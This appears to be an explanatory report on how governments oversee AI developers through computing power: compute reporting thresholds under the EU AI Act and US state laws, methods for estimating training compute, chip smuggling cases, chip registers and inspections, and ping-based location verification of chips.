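# Levers for overseeing AI development: which exist and how new ones can be built

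## What an oversight lever is, and why computing power offers several

Governments and independent auditors oversee AI development by finding out what AI companies are building, checking whether the companies' own accounts are accurate, and intervening when a law or a danger calls for it. A lever is any practical means they can use to see, check or change what an AI developer does, such as a duty on companies to report, a register of chips, a right to read internal records, or a court that can impose a fine. Researchers also call a lever an "affordance", a word psychologists coined for what an object allows someone to do with it.

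### How companies build and run AI models

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, software processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. One complete round of this process is a training run. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A large training run uses thousands of chips, whereas a single copy of the finished model needs perhaps a few dozen, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen researchers from universities, think tanks and OpenAI.

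AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first made to draw images on screens). Operators link thousands of them into clusters inside data centres, which are industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Most AI development uses chips that the developer rents from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. This matters for oversight because the cloud company also holds records of the work.

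"Compute" means this computing work, or the hardware that does it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP counts an amount of work and FLOP/s a speed, much as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. Four quantities give the total for a training run:

total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip in FLOP/s × share of that speed achieved × running time in seconds

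Ten thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP if they run at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general models, and laws usually identify them by training compute, revenue or spending.

### Seeing, checking and acting

Suppose a law requires any developer whose training run exceeds 3 × 10^25 FLOP to test the model for dangerous abilities before release. The training run of the developer with the ten thousand chips exceeds this threshold, but the developer skips the tests.

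If nobody has a duty to report training runs, the regulator may never learn that this one took place. Sastry and colleagues give the similar example of a legal system, which can penalize only the violations it knows about.

If the developer also has a duty to report, it could still file a form that falsely gives the running time as 80 days. The total would then come to about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold, and nothing on the form would look wrong. To catch the false figure, the regulator needs another source for at least one of the four quantities, perhaps the cloud company's invoices or a log from the chips themselves.

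Suppose, finally, that the invoices prove the 100 days. If the law gives the regulator no power to fine the company, order the tests or hold up the release, the regulator can only publish its findings and hope that customers or investors care. Sometimes they will, but a developer that doesn't mind the bad press can carry on as before.

So a rule on training runs needs a way to detect runs, a way to check the figures reported for them and a way to act on the findings. One lever can serve more than one of these purposes. An inspection, for example, can both uncover undeclared runs and check the figures for declared ones.

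### Where the idea comes from

*Affordances for states* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, lists kinds of action open to a government, including regulating and investigating, nationalising companies, funding research, sharing information and making treaties. The list is short and gives no argument, but Stein-Perlman explains the reasoning in an essay of the same year, *Framing AI strategy*. There, an affordance is a possible action that a government or company would take if someone proposed it. Affordances are worth looking for because there are probably good actions that these bodies would happily take but would never think of. A comment on the essay gives the windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to share extraordinary profits, as an example. Companies are unlikely to invent such a clause, but they can adopt a ready-made one fairly easily.

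*Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review, defines a lever as a tool that a key actor can use to shape the outcome of AI development, the conditions around it or other actors' choices. This is much broader than oversight, since it also covers research prizes and consumer boycotts. The review sorts levers by who can use them. Chip makers and their suppliers can track stocks and flows of chips, exploit chokepoints in the supply chain, or build performance caps and shutdown mechanisms into the hardware. Legislatures can require licensing, impose bans or extend existing law, while journalists and employees can expose what goes on inside a company.

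Neither list explains how to create new levers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question from the engineering side. According to the paper, technical work helps governance in three ways. It can show where intervention is needed, as when researchers who track progress in AI video see a wave of convincing fakes coming. It can show decision-makers which of their options would work. It can also add options. For instance, better methods for testing a model through its answers alone would let outside auditors do more without seeing the model's weights. The paper sets out a grid of the capacities governance needs (assessment, access, verification, security and so on) and the targets they apply to (data, compute, models and deployment), and fills it with unsolved problems. Watermarks, hidden signals that mark a text or image as the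 work of AI, show why this work matters, because policymakers in several places took up the idea while it was still unclear whether the available methods could do what they wanted.

### Whether new instruments bring rules with them

In *Building technology to drive AI governance*, Jacob Steinhardt, of the AI evaluation group Transluce, argues that technology repeatedly drives governance by lowering costs and by measuring problems, which makes them visible and regulation feasible. Steinhardt's examples include the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which regulators can measure a car's fuel economy consistently. Fuel-economy standards would have been impractical without it. Another is pasteurisation, which became cheap enough for safe milk to become the norm. Steinhardt thinks AI is short of both good measurement and low costs. Developers largely decide how to measure their own systems,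 so a legal duty to evaluate them is hard to enforce, and thorough evaluation by outsiders is still expensive. Steinhardt advises engineers to build the missing tools rather than move into politics.

The lead example is methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. Oil and gas sites leaked huge quantities of it until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. Steinhardt writes that this led the EU to require "satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports".

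The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2024) requires the European Commission to set up a public monitoring tool that draws on satellite data. The Commission must also notify governments of very large leaks and ask them for information about the leak and the remedy. The duties on importers depend mainly on monitoring, reporting and verifying emissions where the fuel comes from, and satellite data supports this work.

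The United Nations runs a methane alert system that combines data from more than 30 satellite instruments, and it has contributed to more than 40 cases of methane reduction since 2024, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UN press release. Those reductions would have been hard to achieve without the satellites. But only about 12 per cent of the system's alerts drew any response in 2025, according to *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, guidance for governments from the International Energy Agency. A UN official says in the press release that the challenge is now acting on emissions rather than finding them. The agency advises governments to give officials clear legal authority to make operators answer alerts and fix leaks, and enough resources to follow up.

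The EU itself then became less willing to act. Its member states were supposed to have penalty rules by August 2025, but most still had none in July 2026, when the Commission recommended that they suspend penalties from 2027 through 2029, as Global ELR's *EU Methane Regulation European Commission recommends delaying penalties* (2026) explains. In November the member states and the European Parliament agreed to delay importers' reporting duties from January 2027 to January 2029. Arab News' *EU countries, Parliament agree to delay methane regulation by two years* (2026) describes pressure from France and the United States, and worries about energy supply during the war with Iran. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers*, Parliament approved the delay by 341 votes to 224, and only the member states' formal endorsement remained.

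The satellites worked as well in November 2026 as they had a year before, so this case is good evidence for the standard objection to Steinhardt, that technical means cannot replace political will. Reuel and colleagues warn of a similar mistake, techno-solutionism, which is the habit of relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values and power. Steinhardt does not quite deny the objection, claiming only that political will is not the sole bottleneck. Perhaps each makes the other more effective, so that little gets done when either is nearly absent. Cheap measurement lets a government with a mild interest in a problem act on it, and a determined government can pay for instruments that don't exist yet.

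There is also a case for building levers while the will to use them is still weak. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building their capacity to govern it. A government following that plan would want its levers ready before it knew what it would use them for. Koonin (2026), a Hoover Institution paper, argues, however, that a verification problem makes enforcement at the AI frontier fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Steinhardt's analogy is not much help if nothing about AI development can be measured from outside the way a methane plume can. Compute is the best candidate for something that can be measured that way.

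### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

To make a model, developers need skilled people and three technical inputs, which are data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best of these inputs to govern, partly because it matters so much to the result. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months, and developers kept paying for more because it reliably produced better models. The rest of the argument concerns four properties of compute.

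Large computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the size of one Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A building that houses a cluster this size needs permits and a grid connection, and it usually shows up in satellite images.

Computing power is excludable: whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, as a last resort by unplugging them. A chip running one customer's work is also unavailable to other customers. By contrast, a company can keep data and algorithms secret for a time, but once they are published or stolen, anyone can copy them easily. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

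Compute is also quantifiable. Officials can count chips, look up their speed, and work out whether a given cluster could have carried out a given training run. Nobody has a comparable unit for the quality of an algorithm, let alone the talent of a research team, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track people.

Finally, a handful of companies control the supply. When the report came out in early 2024, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU designs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. A rule that binds a few such firms therefore affects nearly every large cluster in the world.

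Compute is the only input that Sastry and colleagues score "high" on all four properties. They score data, algorithms and the trained model "low" for detectability. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but the trained model's low score suggests that oversight is easier during training than after somebody has released or stolen the model's weights. After that, copies can run on small numbers of chips almost anywhere, and no regulator will find them all, whereas a training run is much harder to hide.

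The same report lists many weaknesses of compute as a point of control. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, and most data centres do much work unrelated to AI. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed limit in FLOP catches fewer models with that ability over time. Some specialised models may be dangerous while using too little compute for any compute rule to cover them. Developers might also learn to spread a training run across many smaller sites. Monitoring can expose trade secrets or private data, which is why the report recommends exempting small-scale computing.

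For these reasons, compute can supply several levers but not a complete set. Someone still has to examine the models and listen to the people who build them, and only law can make a company change what it does. All the levers below need money and trained staff.

| Function | Main levers | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| See | Reports of large training runs; records of where chips go after sale; incident reports; whistleblowers | The overseer does not know that there is anything to look into |
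| Check | Location checks on chips; verification of computing work; audits with access to models, records and staff | The overseer has to take the developer's word |
| Act | Legal powers to demand information, order changes, impose fines or stop a release; limits built into chips | The overseer can prove a violation and do little about it |

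## Making developers report large training runs

A reporting rule requires a developer to tell a public authority about a large training run, ideally before the run begins. The rule must specify which companies it covers, what triggers a report, what the report contains, when it is due, and who receives it. Sastry and colleagues list such reports, from both developers and cloud companies, as one way to make AI development visible to governments.

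The United States introduced an early reporting requirement in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Developers had to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order also covered computing clusters with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). About 44,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would reach that speed together, and running at 40 per cent of it, they would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks it had shown by then that governments can administer compute reporting, though nobody had found out how accurate the reports would be if a developer wanted to deceive.

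### How the European Union's duty works

The most concrete duty now in force comes from the EU's AI Act and applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets the Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they don't bind companies.

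The duty falls on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The duty applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not they charge for the model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Some models pass this test but still fall outside the rules. One of the Commission's examples is a speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is excluded because it does only one job well.

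The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider with a lower estimate must keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's life, including after release.

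This early estimate makes the duty much more useful. Ten thousand B200 chips running at 40 per cent of top speed pass 10^25 FLOP after 13 days. If the two weeks began only then, a provider could lawfully wait until day 27 of a 30-day run to report it.

In a short notification, the provider states the compute to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate. The provider can also argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission advises supporting this argument with actual or forecast test results, the number of parameters and details of the training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards don't support the argument, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they address. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify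 the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

The weak point in this coverage is that it depends on a link to the market. A company that trained a very large model only for its own use would not clearly fit the definition of a provider. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, instead covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a sufficiently large model.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

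The Commission accepts two methods, one that starts from the model and another that starts from the hardware. The model-based formula is:

C = 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the weights and any other numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

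Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR also puts this model at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is almost four times the EU threshold.

The formula suits "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design and use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so P has to be the number of active parameters. The formula also leaves out any computing done outside the training passes, such as generating artificial training data.

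The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (N), the running time in seconds (L), each chip's top speed (H) and the share of that speed achieved, or utilisation (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40 per cent utilisation. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so:

10,000 × 2,592,000 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

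This run is well above the EU's threshold and about a quarter of the way to 10^26. If the developer changes the number of chips partway through, it applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

A regulator can check some of these four quantities more easily than others. A cloud company's invoices should show the number of chips and the running time, and the manufacturer publishes the top speed, but the utilisation usually comes from the developer alone. A regulator that distrusts that figure can set U to 100 per cent to get a ceiling on the total, which is 5.8 × 10^25 in this example. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the run cannot have crossed it, provided the chip count and the running time are right.

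Under the Commission's guidelines, the total for the systemic-risk test should also cover all computing that contributes to the model's abilities, including later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and the generation of private synthetic data, even data that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips run faster at lower precision, so the developer has to calculate with the chip's top speed for the number format used in the run.

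Finally, the Commission allows a 30 per cent margin of error in estimates of compute. A developer could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, send no notification, and actually use 1.04 × 10^25. A legislator wanting to catch every run above 10^25 under this margin would have to set the trigger at about 7.7 × 10^24.

### A published declaration: the Thomson models

Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal, tax and news information, trained two models called Thomson in 2026. It started from Qwen models, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports the compute used in each stage of training, calculated with the Commission's hardware formula.

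The larger model began as Qwen3.5-397B. The team trained it first on more text (continued pre-training), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally by having it attempt tasks and learn from scores (reinforcement learning). Other AI models, running on 32 separate chips, did much of the scoring. All the chips were B200s, each with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

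| Stage | Chips | Hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
| Preference training, stage 1 | 64 | 6.2 | 66% | 2.13 × 10^21 |
| Preference training, stage 2 | 64 | 9.5 | 66% | 3.25 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 64 | 35% | 3.76 × 10^22 |
| Scoring for stage 1 | 32 | 64 | 35% | 5.80 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.40 × 10^23 |
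| Scoring for stage 2 | 32 | 137 | 56% | 2.00 × 10^22 |
| Total | | | | 4.60 × 10^23 |

The total is less than a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Even at full utilisation, the chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the model does not trigger the stricter duties.

This account is more detailed than the EU requires, and it shows how uncertain some of the numbers are. The team measured utilisation while training the smaller Thomson model and applied the results to the larger one. They report utilisation of 35 per cent, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points, for the first stage of reinforcement learning. If they had assumed 30 per cent throughout, the total would have been less than half as large.

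The model-based formula gives a much bigger discrepancy. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, and the team budgeted 200 billion tokens for continued pre-training. Six times 17 billion times 200 billion is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a twelfth of the figure declared for that stage. One likely explanation is that the 85 per cent measures how much of the time the chips were busy, rather than how close they came to their top arithmetic speed. The Commission's phrase "average percentage of GPU utilisation" could mean either. Both results are far below 10^25 FLOP, but for a larger run such a gap could decide whether the duty applies. A regulator could reduce the problem by defining utilisation precisely and asking for both estimates.

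The declaration also leaves out the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen. Under the Commission's annex, developers who build on existing weights should include the compute used to produce those weights in the cumulative total. Including it would probably not change the result. By the model-based formula, the combined total would reach 10^25 only if Qwen3.5-397B had been trained on more than 90 trillion tokens, and the largest training set among the Commission's examples is 36 trillion tokens.

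A separate EU test decides when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. Usually, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If Qwen3.5-397B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, its training took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and Thomson's 4.6 × 10^23 is an eighth of that. But if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model is not in the systemic-risk class, the threshold drops to a third of 10^23 FLOP. Thomson's figure is about 14 times that. So whether the same modification makes a company a provider can depend on what another company has published about its training data.

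### Compute, revenue or capability as the trigger

American states have chosen different triggers from the EU's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer has heavier duties if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses revenue of $500 million to identify large developers.

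| Rule | Trigger | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, then systemic-risk duties | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety information and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Registration, a published safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
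| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

Unlike the EU, neither state requires a developer to report a compute figure before training. California uses the number of operations only to determine who has to comply, and each developer works that out for itself.

The main advantage of compute as a trigger is that a developer knows it before training, when it has booked the chips but has no model to test. The Commission also favors compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that is fairly easy to estimate. The Commission admits that this number is an imperfect proxy for ability and says it may consider test results in future.

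Thomson shows how imperfect the proxy can be. On the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues chose, the larger Thomson model averaged 78.5 per cent, against 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 73.0 for the Qwen model it started from. The final training run cost less than $450,000. The benchmarks lean towards legal work, and on coding Thomson scored 39.9 per cent against 57.4 for Opus 4.8. Still, a few dozen engineers and scientists produced a model that came close to a leading commercial one on many tasks, with declared compute far below every general threshold in the table.

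Revenue is easier to verify than compute, since large companies have audited accounts. A revenue test also spares universities and small firms, which may be the main political reason for having one. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company is training. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any customers could do a very large training run, while plenty of companies with $500 million in revenue train no AI models. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, it is also slow to cover a company that grows quickly. California addresses part of this problem by giving every frontier developer some duties, whatever its revenue, and reserving the heavier ones for large companies.

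Measured capability is closest to what regulators care about, but reliable results arrive only once much of the training is over. The results also depend on who runs the tests, which for now is mostly the developer, and on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities. The EU gives capability a secondary role. A provider whose training run exceeds 10^25 FLOP can use test results to contest the classification, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

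Compute seems the best of the three triggers for a reporting duty alone. A declaration consists of a number and an explanation, so catching some unremarkable models does little harm. Audits and safety measures cost much more, so the case for basing them on capability is stronger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly argues that the EU's compute threshold should not alone determine which safety measures a provider must adopt.

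### Where reporting breaks down

The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers supply about themselves, as Ansari points out in the paper on hardware, and none has set up an independent technical means of checking them. They also could not easily detect a training run that a developer never reported. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to report honestly, but it does not help the Commission identify those who don't.

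Even before better technical checks exist, the regulator could check developers' reports against separate reports from cloud companies. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would total each customer's chip-hours and set warnings for when the total reaches fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The proposal would not cover developers that own their chips, and a cloud company cannot see what its customers do on other companies' clouds.

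Thresholds also go out of date. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be only a tenth of the largest run in about 20 months. It will then cover many models far from the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

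Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models, but also more of the efficient, capable ones. France and Germany have pushed for an increase to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have supported a revision. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to move the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. But the steady improvement of algorithms is a reason to lower it, since capable models can be trained with less compute. No single number can solve both problems, so the choice depends on whether the regulator is more worried about needless paperwork or about missing capable models.

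The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and Article 51 of the Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). The Act sets no formula or timetable for such changes. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update. In July, the EU amended other parts of the AI Act but kept the original schedule for the duties on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*). In September, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

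This suggests that a power to revise a threshold is not enough. A fixed date for each review, with published reasons if the threshold stays the same, would make delay harder. California's SB 53 goes partway by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature still has to adopt them.

Developers can also keep a project below a threshold by splitting up the training. The usual remedy is cumulative counting, which adds together all the stages that contribute to a model. The EU follows a model from the start of its large pre-training run through everything the provider later does to it, and California adds later modifications to the original run. Cumulative counting depends on the records that one company passes to the next, and the missing Qwen figure in the Thomson declaration shows how easily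 those records can be incomplete.

Inference is harder to fit into the scheme. A finished model can often do better if it reasons for longer, makes several attempts at a problem or works through software that gives it tools and a memory. None of this adds to its training compute. In an illustration by Ansari, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass takes only 10^24 in a model that makes heavy use of inference. The EU threshold ignores the compute a model uses after release, as did the former American one. The Commission counts inference used to produce private training data, but not inference used to answer users.

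Adding inference to the total would be awkward because, unlike a training run, which is one long job for an identifiable customer, inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them automated. Monitoring those requests also affects the privacy of the people who use the model. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful as a first screen but need to be combined with separate controls on deployed models. Of 20 possible controls, 15 already have some supporting commercial technology, though Ansari rates none as adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. A more modest option would be to have developers declare how much compute per task they allowed when testing a model, and report again if customers can later use far more.

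Most of these repairs combine triggers. Regulators can require a short notice before any training run above a low compute threshold, then use test results to decide which models need closer attention, and use a revenue test to limit the heaviest paperwork to companies that can afford it. The EU already does some of this, since the Commission can classify models below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But providers of these models have no duty to notify the Commission, so it has to find out about the models' abilities some other way.

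## Tracing AI chips after they are sold

A regulator who knows which companies hold advanced chips, and how many, can tell who is able to carry out a large training run. The regulator can also check a developer's declared chip count against an outside record. Chips are easiest to count at the factory. After the first sale, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre, and any of them can send it somewhere else.

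Most practical experience with tracing chips comes from American export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had to find out whether chips sold to other countries end up in China. A regulator could use the same methods to find out who holds large numbers of chips in its own country.

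### How chips go missing

Smugglers may have moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate quoted in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The figure is very uncertain because prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have to guess how much more went undetected.

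Smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and then disappears, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shipment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork that gave Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

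The checks meant to catch chip smuggling have been weak. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they use the machines and to accept inspections in person. But GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that local salespeople, who have an interest in selling more, often do these checks, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In a case against employees of the server maker Super Micro over $510 million worth of servers, the defendants allegedly showed American inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers.

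The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It bought $4.6 billion worth of hardware, according to research by the nonprofit C4ADS (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, and it inspected the site with Singaporean officials a month later (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe*). Officials had to request this basic information about a multi-billion-dollar buyer long after the chips had left the factory. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia counted all its chips there. The criminal investigation continues.

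### Registers, inspections and sworn statements

A chip register would give officials that information from the start. At a minimum, each entry would need the chip's identity, its current owner, the site where it is supposed to be, and the date and method of the last check. Sellers already have most of the identity and ownership information in their sales records, but keeping an entry correct after a resale is harder. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip (CNAS, 2025).

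A government could also look for large data centres and work backwards to their chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track the chips themselves, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller sites. They would establish where every chip is at some starting date, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and track it continuously from then on. Any chips missed in the first count stay untracked, which is a good reason to start a register early.

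A register's reliability depends on how it is checked, and sworn statements are the cheapest check. A company certifies that its chips are where it said they would be, and can face penalties if it lied. This works reasonably well for a large firm with assets and a reputation to lose, but does very little against a shell company that intends to vanish. A draft of the Chip Security Act published by the House Rules Committee reflects this difference. It accepts periodic certifications from companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries, but only where the Commerce Department finds that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips.

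Inspectors who visit in person can check much more, and they don't have to look at every chip. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips and 500 are missing. An inspector who picks 60 entries from the register at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The inspector, not the host, has to choose the sample. It also helps to verify each chip's identity electronically, because a dummy server can carry a real label.

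Audits also work better when sites don't expect them. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a short blog post by a non-lawyer, objects that a site that knows about a visit in advance can move things in or out. The objection seems right, and Commerce could address it by requiring random or short-notice visits in its regulations.

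Video inspections avoid the travel that in-person inspections require, but they are easier to stage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that a host might now use AI to generate the video feed. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose a single smuggling route, but they can't monitor hundreds of thousands of chips for years.

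### Timing a chip's reply

The most promising way to do that is delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be close by. A check works like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a private key, a secret number, inside each chip and records a matching public key in the register.
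2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge containing a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the random number with its private key and sends the result back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and uses the public key to check the signature. Only something that holds the private key could have produced it, and only after the random number arrived.
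5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.
6. The landmark repeats the test and keeps the fastest reply. Other landmarks can do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.

The conversion in step 5 is:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance from the landmark to the chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. The signal covers the distance twice, hence the division by two. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km/s. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

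200,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,000 km

So the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, and network equipment and signing the reply take up part of the 10 milliseconds. A careful verifier shouldn't subtract an estimate of these delays, since a cheat could use a faster route than the estimate assumes. For the same reason, it may be wise to use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km/s, which radio links nearly reach. This raises the limit to 1,500 km.

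Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, an island in southern China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and Shanghai is about 3,800 km from it.

| Fastest reply | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | What the landmark learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | The chip is in or near Singapore, which fits the declaration |
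| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | The chip is not in Hainan or Shanghai |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Hainan is ruled out only if the whole route is fibre |
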